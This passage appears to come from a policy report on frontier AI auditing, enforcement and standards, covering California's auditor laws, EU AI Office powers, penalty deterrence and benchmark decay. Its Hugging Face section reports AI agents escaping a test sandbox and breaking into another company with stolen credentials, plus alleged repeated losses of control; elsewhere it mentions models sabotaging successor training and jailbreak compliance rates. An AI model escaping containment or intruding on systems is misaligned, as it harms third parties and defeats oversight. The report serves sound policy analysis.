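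For AI, a central fund could collect fees from developers and assign them evaluators from a short list of qualified ones. Anthropic's proposal mentions pooled or government funding for this reason. Developers might object to showing their most valuable secrets to an evaluator they didn't choose, but they could veto any with a real conflict of interest, such as also working for a competitor.

### California's two laws on auditors

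California legislators have tried repeatedly to require AI audits. SB 53 lost its audit clause before it passed, and so did bills on health-care AI and companion chatbots. The California Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups gave one likely reason in a letter opposing AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors. They called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked both standard procedures and rules for auditors' conduct.

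On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws meant to create such a profession. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The table follows the enacted texts, as given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

| | AB 1405: registered auditor | SB 813: IVO |
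|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | The Government Operations Agency registers auditors that supply the required information | The same agency, after judging the auditor's expertise |
| When | Register due by 1 January 2029 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| Independence | No interest likely to impair objectivity, and no auditing of its own work | No operational dependence on the company, and no fee that depends on the result |
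| Losing the status | The agency can remove an auditor for a violation, after written notice and a chance to fix or contest it | The agency must write procedures for suspension and termination |
| Must developers use one? | No, but from 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of controls needed to comply with state law | No |

Registration under AB 1405 resembles a business listing more than a professional licence. Auditors must describe their services, name the standards they use and explain any claims about the accuracy of their methods. They don't have to pass an exam, but each audit team must collectively have the necessary skills. Auditors must follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and there may be few such standards for frontier models.

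The independence rules don't stop individual auditors from accepting a job with the client as soon as the audit ends. Individuals can't negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, and auditors can't assign anyone who worked on the matter for the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also barred individuals from joining the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law doesn't. This matters because there are few frontier developers and they pay very well.

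Licensed accountants can mostly follow their own profession's rules instead, and the state's Board of Accountancy, which has experience disciplining accountants, investigates complaints about them. However, an accountant's licence doesn't show that someone can test a model for dangerous capabilities.

Neither law requires auditors to publish their findings. Under AB 1405 the report goes to the client, though it must list anything the auditor couldn't assess. IVOs must report to the agency and the legislature every year, but these reports cover their methods, funding and governance, so legislators may not learn which models failed.

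Developers also have little legal reason to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have had courts presume that a developer whose model an approved body had certified had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have brought IVOs customers quickly, but it would also have given developers a strong reason to seek a lenient certifier.

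The two laws therefore build a supply of auditors before there is much demand. This order makes some sense, since requiring audits before there are enough qualified auditors would produce bad ones. But firms may not train specialists for customers they might never get. Cost is another obstacle. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an agency estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the register. If the final version cost as much and 50 registered auditors split the full cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that more easily than a university lab.

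### Regulatory markets and lenient verifiers

The idea of approved private verifiers resembles a proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under the proposal, the government would decide what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and companies would have to buy oversight from a government-licensed private regulator of their choice. The government could withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients' results were poor. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of checking, and they could pay salaries that a government agency can't.

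SB 813 keeps the approved private firms but leaves out the duty to hire one and the required outcome. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, is closer to the theory. It would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records. A federal centre could revoke the IVO's licence or refer a case to the attorney general.

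Companies could choose whichever verifier is easiest to please. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by monitoring the verifiers' results. How well this works depends partly on how many clients each verifier has. Suppose a strict verifier loses the client it fails, while a lenient one risks losing its licence and all its clients. With 30 clients of equal value, being strict is more profitable if the chance of losing the licence is above one in 30. With three clients, the chance has to be above one in three. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, so the government would have to catch lenient verifiers very often.

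Paying verifiers for every fault they find may backfire. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a game-theory model to study incentives in a regulatory market. They warn that if verifiers are rewarded only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies will adjust to how hard the verifiers are looking, and verifiers will then have little reason to invest in better methods. They recommend paying verifiers routinely and withholding the money when the government discovers something they should have caught. The recommendation rests only on a model, but it is similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

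Under either approach, the government must be able to discover what a verifier missed. Catastrophes are too rare for accident rates to reveal much, so the agency would have to retest a random sample of models itself or pay a second evaluator to do it. SB 813 doesn't require such retests, but it does require the agency to write procedures for suspending IVOs, and retests would give the agency evidence to use in those procedures.

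### Outside assessment under the White House accord

The accord's signatories promised outside assessment without saying who is qualified to do it. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) reported that the accord names no auditors. The accord also lets a company use either an auditor or an evaluator, although the two answer different questions. One signatory could have a team attack its newest model for three months, another could pay a consultancy to read its policies for two weeks, and both could say they had kept the promise.

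Two people from audit firms that would profit from stricter rules have publicly criticised this gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells the kind of accredited AI assessments that the article recommends. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, calls for rules on auditors in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). According to its summary, a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. Rules on qualifications can keep out cheap, competent firms as well as incompetent ones.

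Still, their main point is correct, and the Gujarat experiment supports it independently of the audit industry. Desai also concedes that neither technical testers nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system, a point that doesn't especially favour Schellman.

The signatories could fill the gap themselves, since they agreed, according to Mascellino, to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. But companies that write the qualifications for their own auditors have a conflict of interest, so the White House task force would be a better choice to write them. It could start by asking each company to publish its auditor's name, fee, earlier work for the company and list of exclusions. This requires no agreement on how to test a model, and it would let outsiders distinguish the three-month attack from the two-week reading.

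California's rules probably won't help with the first audits because they don't arrive until 2028 and 2029. AB 1405 also covers only audits of controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so an audit of purely voluntary controls might fall outside it. Illinois has a similar problem with timing. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the state's law as requiring an audit by a profession that doesn't exist. The delay until 2028 gives that profession some time to form, but Illinois asks auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and nobody has yet written such standards for frontier models.

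### ISO/IEC 42006 and certification bodies

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on AI management systems. It adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems. Certifiers must show that their auditors understand AI and that they give them enough time for each audit. Under the general standard, they also can't certify a management system they recently helped to design.

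A national accreditation body can then check the certifier. This arrangement is well established in other industries, and a signatory of the accord could use it right away to learn whether its internal control process is sound and whether it follows that process. The certifier wouldn't repeat Alder's biological test, so a company would need a separate evaluator for that.

Some firms are starting to combine the two kinds of work. Desai describes a joint offering from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the company AIUC. It pairs SOC 2, an established accountants' report on how a company protects data, with technical tests of AI agents that AIUC repeats every quarter. Quarterly tests suit products that change every few months much better than an annual certificate does. But the tests mostly cover ordinary business risks, and it is unclear how well they would work for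 the risk of biological weapons.

### What government evaluators can test

Government evaluators don't depend on fees from the companies they test, and some have access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. But without the legal power to demand access, they can test only what a developer offers them or what anyone can obtain.

Evaluators can test any model whose weights are online without the developer's cooperation. In September 2025 the US agency CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it had downloaded and run on its own computers. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. A US agency may not be neutral about Chinese competitors, but outsiders can download the same weights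 and repeat the tests.

Closed models are harder to evaluate. An evaluator can use the public version like any customer, but it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model or switch off the safeguards. It also can't demand logs, interviews with staff or access to the most capable internal model. A developer that dislikes the results can decline to cooperate next time, which puts pressure on the evaluator even though the developer doesn't pay it.

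The federal review of new models is voluntary too. It covers national security risks, according to Newsday (2026), so a good result would be weak evidence about other harms. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked President Trump on 9 September 2026 to publish the review's framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish which risks they test for, how they choose models and what they do when a model performs badly.

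## Investigating and penalising breaches

An auditor who discovers that Alder skipped the biological test it promised can report it, but only a public authority or a court can penalise Alder. Even under a binding rule, Alder may face little risk of a penalty, because enforcement can fail at any step between the skipped test and the fine.

### From the breach to the fine

Somebody first has to find out that Alder skipped the test. A skipped test leaves no trace outside the company, so California's attorney general may have to wait for an employee to come forward or for a contradiction in Alder's published reports. The attorney general then needs Alder's records and someone with enough technical knowledge to notice that the "biological assessment" in the file concerns an older model. Lawyers have to prove the breach in court, a judge has to set a penalty, and Alder can appeal. Even if Alder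 loses and pays, somebody should check that it runs the test next time.

The chance of a penalty is the product of the chances of success at each step. Suppose the attorney general has a 50% chance of learning about the breach, an 80% chance of then getting the right records, a 75% chance of understanding them and a 70% chance of proving the case. Alder would have only a 21% chance of paying a penalty, even though each step has at least a 50% chance of success.

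An early dispute under SB 53 shows how a case can stall. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI believes it complied and says the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Outsiders noticed the possible breach, which is usually the hardest step, but a company that wrote the rule can still dispute what it meant.

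The table compares three ways of penalising a developer. The last column covers the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

| Step | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | FTC, deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of a breach | Incident reports, employees, the press | Incident reports, alerts from a scientific panel, complaints from companies that build on the model | Complaints, the press |
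| Getting information | The attorney general's ordinary subpoena powers | Information requests, with fines for refusing or misleading | Legal demands for documents and testimony |
| Understanding it | The law creates no technical unit | AI Office staff and outside experts | FTC staff |
| Proof | The company broke its framework or another duty in the law | The company broke the Act intentionally or negligently | A claim was likely to mislead customers about something important to them |
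| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Usually no fine for a first offence, but fines for breaking a later order |
| Appeal | State courts | The EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine | Federal courts |
| Correction | The penalty clause doesn't mention it; other state laws allow court orders | Corrective measures, up to withdrawing the model | An order, often lasting 20 years |

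California's main weakness is its small penalties. The EU has much stronger powers but few independent ways to check what developers tell it. The FTC struggles most with proof, because it is hard to show that a developer lied when the developer promised nothing specific.

Appeals can be slow. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case in 2009, and the EU's courts didn't settle that the fine was invalid until 2024. An AI developer could release dozens of models in that time.

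### When a penalty deters

In the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to test, a large enough expected penalty made testing the better choice. The same reasoning works with real fines. A company does better by complying only if

*G* < *c* × *F* + *L*

where *G* is what it gains from the breach, *c* is the chance of a penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty and *L* is whatever else it expects to lose, such as customers or legal fees.

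Suppose Alder has a turnover of $50 billion a year, and that skipping the test lets it release a model a month early and earn an extra $100 million. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or about ten and a half minutes of Alder's turnover. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the maximum is 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion. The table uses the 21% chance from above and leaves out other losses.

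| | SB 53 maximum | EU maximum | One-tenth of the EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | $1 million | $1.5 billion | $150 million |
| Expected penalty | $210,000 | $315 million | $31.5 million |
| Chance of a penalty needed to outweigh a $100 million gain | Not possible | 6.7% | 67% |

SB 53's fine can't deter this breach even if Alder is certain to pay it. The attorney general might find several violations in one episode, such as a skipped test and a false statement about it, but more than 100 maximum fines would be needed to outweigh the gain. The EU's maximum fine is easily large enough to outweigh it, but the Commission must take account of the gravity and duration of the breach, so the actual fine could be lower. At a tenth of the maximum, Alder would again do better by skipping the test.

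SB 53 therefore depends heavily on *L*. Alder could lose a government contract worth far more than $1 million for lying about biological testing, but only if somebody discovered the lie.

Large fines can also make companies less frank about accidents, and neither law counters this by punishing concealment more heavily than the original breach. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million for both false statements and skipped tests, and the EU caps them at 3% for both misleading the Commission and breaking the underlying duty.

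A court order can cost a company more than either fine. If a judge made Alder delay its next model by a month, it would lose about $100 million on the same assumptions, or 100 times the maximum fine under SB 53. Making Alder give up its profits from a breach wouldn't be enough on its own to deter it, because it would still keep the profits from any breach that wasn't detected.

### What the EU AI Office can do

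The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission's formal powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WSGR. The Commission exercises these powers through the AI Office. They apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

The AI Office can start by requesting documents and information. If the answers aren't sufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

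The Commission can then ask the company to correct a breach or, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns, to reduce the risk. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out that the Commission can also fine a company just for refusing an information request. Before imposing any fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond.

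So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Its staff say they prefer to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR. A Commission official quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* promised providers a "constructive dialogue". In *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, Borak (2026) expected the office to begin with issues common to all providers, such as safety and security.

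In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission hasn't announced a fine or a market restriction against either company.

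In an open letter to EU leaders, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell ask the Commission to follow its questions with the full range of its powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also argue that the EU should build the capacity to verify what providers declare about themselves, such as evaluation results and the amount of computing power used, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on those declarations.

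The Commission has a reasonable case for starting with dialogue. Developers may explain a failure more candidly before lawyers get involved, and a badly prepared fine could be overturned in court. The Commission had also held its powers for less than four months. But a dialogue leaves almost no public record, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer has fixed a problem or is only talking about it. The Commission could publish a date by which it will either accept the companies' answers or begin an evaluation.

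The letter's request for verification seems more urgent than its request for escalation. If Alder tells the AI Office that 15% of untrained people succeeded with its model's help, the office can't fine Alder for giving a false figure unless somebody can show that it is false. Figures for computing power need verifying too, because a company that understates them might avoid the duties for models with systemic risk altogether.

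### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Later accounts describe hundreds of agents. Fortune reported that Hugging Face dated the attack to 9–13 July and counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

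OpenAI says it learned about the attack days later from the victim, Hugging Face, which had discovered it. Neither OpenAI nor any regulator had noticed it. If the agents had broken into a small company with less skilled security staff, the attack might have gone undiscovered for much longer.

Several rules could have applied, but none fitted well:

- SB 53's reporting duty probably did not apply, because of the law's narrow definition of an incident. OpenAI still had to follow its own safety framework, including whatever it said there about internal use.
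- California's computer crime law bans knowingly accessing someone else's computers without permission. The difficulty is proving what OpenAI knew.
- The EU AI Act already required providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone until three weeks after the attack. OpenAI could also argue that the Act exempts research and testing on models that aren't yet on the market. Against that, the Act's preamble calls on providers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life.

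The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million rather than going straight to court. He also asked for the full records of what the agents had done, so that researchers could study them.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September, accusing OpenAI of breaking the computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST must still prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI acted "knowingly". OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop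 its AI agents hacking again* (2026). Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November, four months after the attack.

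The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mixes facts that OpenAI accepts with accusations that no court has yet tested.

| Point | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI's own announcement | Admitted |
| OpenAI has lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | Bonta, citing what OpenAI told the attorney general's office | Alleged admission |
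| OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack | Bonta | Allegation |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and monitoring | Bonta | Allegation |
| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | Bonta | Allegation; OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |

The dispute over obstruction shows that a subpoena doesn't guarantee useful information. Bonta alleges that OpenAI replied with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. A judge can order a company to hand over more, but this adds months to the case, and the company may already have replaced the models involved.

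The two laws named at the head of the complaint, a ban on unfair competition and a law against public nuisances, are much older than SB 53 and offer Bonta several advantages. Under the unfair competition law, the state needs to show only that a statement was likely to deceive people, whereas SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Bonta can also ask the judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a fine.

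California's unfair competition law can lead to larger fines than SB 53, even though its maximum is $2,500 per violation, because a company can commit a violation with every misleading message it sends. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each communication. A total that large is unlikely under SB 53, where a skipped test might count as a single violation.

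The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise by OpenAI. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers the public much as a factory leaking toxic smoke does. American courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. California judges have made paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, while Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a nuisance case over opioids in 2021 because it didn't want to extend the law to the sale of ordinary products. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during OpenAI's own experiments, which is arguably closer to a factory leak than selling paint or opioids is.

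### When a broken promise becomes deception

The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. If Alder advertises that it tests every model in a sealed environment, but its engineers know the environment has an open internet connection, the FTC has a good case.

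Vague promises like Birch's mostly fall outside this legal test, and some specific ones can too. If Alder sincerely promised to run a test next year and then changed its mind, the promise did not misrepresent its intentions at the time, though continuing to advertise it would be deceptive. The FTC might also struggle to show that a lie about tests for biological weapons affected a bank's choice of chatbot, since the bank may care little about those tests.

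Deception law also protects the people who relied on the promise, and they may not be the people the model harms. OpenAI's agents would have done the same damage to Hugging Face if OpenAI had published nothing about its safeguards. Even without a promise, the FTC can act against "unfair" practices that cause substantial harm people can't reasonably avoid. But it must show that the harm outweighs the benefits, and a developer will argue that the benefits are large.

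The FTC began looking into Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry isn't a finding that either company broke the law.

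States have been quicker to sue, mostly over harm to ordinary users. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Naming Altman personally could deter executives more than a fine that shareholders pay. In October eight more states filed coordinated suits alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT harmed children and gave dangerous medical advice. These claims are easier to bring to court than claims over a skipped biological test, because they involve identifiable victims.

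Private plaintiffs also filed five new complaints against OpenAI in the same week as the eight states' suits, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. One was a proposed class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, over the collection of children's data. Class actions work well when thousands of customers have each lost a little, but not against a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

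In November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a single case. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order to change the companies' behaviour, but no damages. The nonprofits quote the companies' warnings about catastrophic risk as evidence that the companies know their products are dangerous. If the court accepts this argument, executives may become less willing to discuss risks in public.

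The unfair competition law also requires private plaintiffs such as the nonprofits to show that they have lost money or property themselves. California's supreme court made this easier in 2023, when it let a doctors' association count as a loss the staff time it had spent responding to an insurer's policy. SB 53 is stricter because only the attorney general can seek its penalties, so if Bonta decides not to pursue Alder for its skipped test, nobody else can ask a court to fine it under that law.

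### Federal override and who may enforce

Congress can override SB 53 with federal law. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so the federal government could weaken it in a particular case without passing a law. SB 53 in turn bars California's cities and counties from writing their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

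Federal officials have tried several ways to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That September the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on whether it could override state AI laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed the inquiry (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so any lasting change has to come from the courts, Congress or an agency acting under powers that Congress gave it.

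Two proposals from 2026 show what might replace state enforcement. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the House discussion draft on licensed verifiers, says a federal centre could refer cases to the attorney general. The Next Web reported in October that a bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would override some state laws and let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

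Congress has good reasons to write the rules. The usual one is that developers shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of them, and federal agencies also have classified information that a state attorney general doesn't. But these reasons don't show that only federal officials should enforce the rules. If only one agency can enforce the law and it decides not to, perhaps because the president is on good terms with the industry, a breach goes unpunished however strict the law is. The EU has a similar problem, since only the Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models.

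Having many enforcers has drawbacks too. An ambitious attorney general may sue for publicity, and courts in different states could order a developer to do incompatible things. Congress handled a similar problem in the federal law on children's online privacy, which sets national rules and overrides inconsistent state ones. State attorneys general can still sue companies that break the federal rules, after notifying the FTC, which can step in. A frontier AI law could do the same, so that Alder would have a single testing rule that more than 50 officials could enforce in court.

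What happens to cases like California's would also depend on how Congress worded an override. A law that displaced only state rules written for frontier models would end SB 53 but leave the unfair competition and nuisance laws in force. If Congress barred states from applying *any* law to how developers build and test their models, Bonta's suit against OpenAI might fail.

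## Revising standards as AI systems change

California can sue OpenAI under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance that are much older than AI, because a ban on misleading people doesn't depend on any particular technology. Technical standards go out of date faster. They have to name tests, numbers and safeguards to be precise enough to enforce, and developers may release several generations of models before a committee can change any of them.

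### What goes out of date

The definition of a threshold can turn out to be ambiguous once models get close to it. In February 2026 Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), set a threshold for AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers couldn't tell whether this meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the pace at which models improve. The two differ because twice as much research doesn't necessarily bring twice as much progress.

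Anthropic chose the second meaning in April, but then had to decide whether to count AI tools that only keep progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without the tools, and with them it stays steady. AI has doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but there is no visible acceleration. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, this doesn't count. Anthropic admits in the policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

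Lists of risks reflect what models could do when they were written. Anthropic (2026) recalls that when it wrote its first policy in 2023, large language models were "essentially chat interfaces", so the obvious danger was a person misusing one. The February 2026 rewrite added the risk that a model with access to a company's systems might sabotage them, for example by manipulating how engineers train its successor.

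Required safeguards can also become outdated. A standard written in early 2026 might sensibly have required a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company met its goal of building an internal method at least as good as all its bounty hunters combined at getting past its biological-weapons filters. A developer that relied only on a bounty would still comply with the standard, but its protection would be weaker than it could be.

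A test is usually out of date once every new model passes it. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer use these tests to argue that the biological risk is low. Passing doesn't prove that the risk is high either, since answering questions about pathogens is much easier than making one. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to get better evidence, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

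### The short life of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to measure how well models fix real software faults. It contained 500 problems that experienced engineers had checked, and developers soon began reporting scores on it when they released new models. Eighteen months later OpenAI stopped using it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

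The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the slow progress was due to the models or the benchmark, engineers examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests could be passed only by using a function name that wasn't in the instructions, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. If those 82 problems couldn't be solved without cheating, the highest legitimate score on the full set would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

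Models had also been trained on some of the answers. The problems came from public software projects that AI developers use as training data, and every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. A higher score therefore partly measured how much of the test had been in a model's training data.

Suppose a 2024 regulation had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. One model might have passed that threshold only because it had memorised answers, while a better model fell short because some of the problems were faulty. Specifying the questions and the pass mark wouldn't have been enough to make the rule fair, because scores also depend on the tools and the amount of computation a model gets. In February 2026 the research group Epoch AI upgraded its software for running the test, and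 the same models scored significantly higher. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

A regulator that relies on a test needs to specify which versions of the questions and the testing software to use, and make someone responsible for retiring the test. Private questions stay useful for longer. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. But a private test can have the same faults as SWE-bench Verified, and fewer people can find them. Publishing each set of questions once it is retired would let outsiders check the old results without spoiling the new test.

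### Guidance written before agents

The 2024 Chinese security document had testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and assess the chatbot's written answers. An AI agent could answer every question acceptably and still delete a customer database or pay the wrong supplier. Guidance for chatbots also tends to assume that a person reads the output before anything happens, but agents often act before anyone has read it.

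Singapore moved early to fill this gap, launching a framework for organisations that use agents on 22 January 2026. It builds on general AI guidance from 2020. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement from the digital ministry (MDDI), lists four kinds of measure: limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, requiring human approval at significant points, testing and controlling the agent technically, and training the people who use it. The framework also covers automation bias, people's tendency to trust a system too much after it has worked well for a while. For example, a person who has approved 500 correct payments may not look closely at the next one.

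The ministry called the framework a living document and asked for case studies. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that an updated version followed on 20 May, which included industry feedback, real cases and new practices for agents that work together or come from other suppliers.

NIST has been slower. Its initiative on agents, launched in February 2026, has three parts: helping industry write standards, supporting shared protocols that let agents work together, and research on matters such as how an agent proves its identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the resulting guidelines as voluntary. In November NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI systems that focuses on agents, open for comment until 18 December. The classification is meant to give the writers of later standards a common vocabulary, so the United States probably won't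 have detailed rules for agents soon.

Singapore could revise its guidance in four months partly because a single agency writes it and compliance is voluntary. NIST's vocabulary may end up in standards and contracts around the world, where mistakes would be harder to undo, so a longer consultation makes sense. Meanwhile, companies are using AI agents under guidance that mostly doesn't mention agents.

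### The average age of a standard

A standard's content is already old when the standard appears, and it keeps ageing until the next edition. If the content is *D* years old at publication and the next edition comes *T* years later, its age rises steadily from *D* to *D* + *T*. On average, the content in use is therefore

*D* + *T*/2

years old. A standard that takes four years to write and has a revision interval of five years has an average age of 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 years. One that takes 18 months and has a new edition every year averages 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 years.

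Revising a standard more often has a limited effect if drafting stays slow. If drafting takes four years, publishing a new edition every year instead of every five years cuts the average age of the standard's content, counted from the start of drafting, only from 6.5 years to 4.5. The committee would also need to work on several editions at once.

Even the fast standard would on average be older than the 18 months for which SWE-bench Verified was useful. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that pace lasted, models would improve as much in 6.5 years as they would have in 13 at the earlier pace, and as much in two years as they would have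 in four. A committee that was barely keeping up before would need to halve both its drafting time and its revision interval to avoid falling behind.

The uncertainty is wide, and METR's measurements have the same weakness as everyone else's. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in the METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

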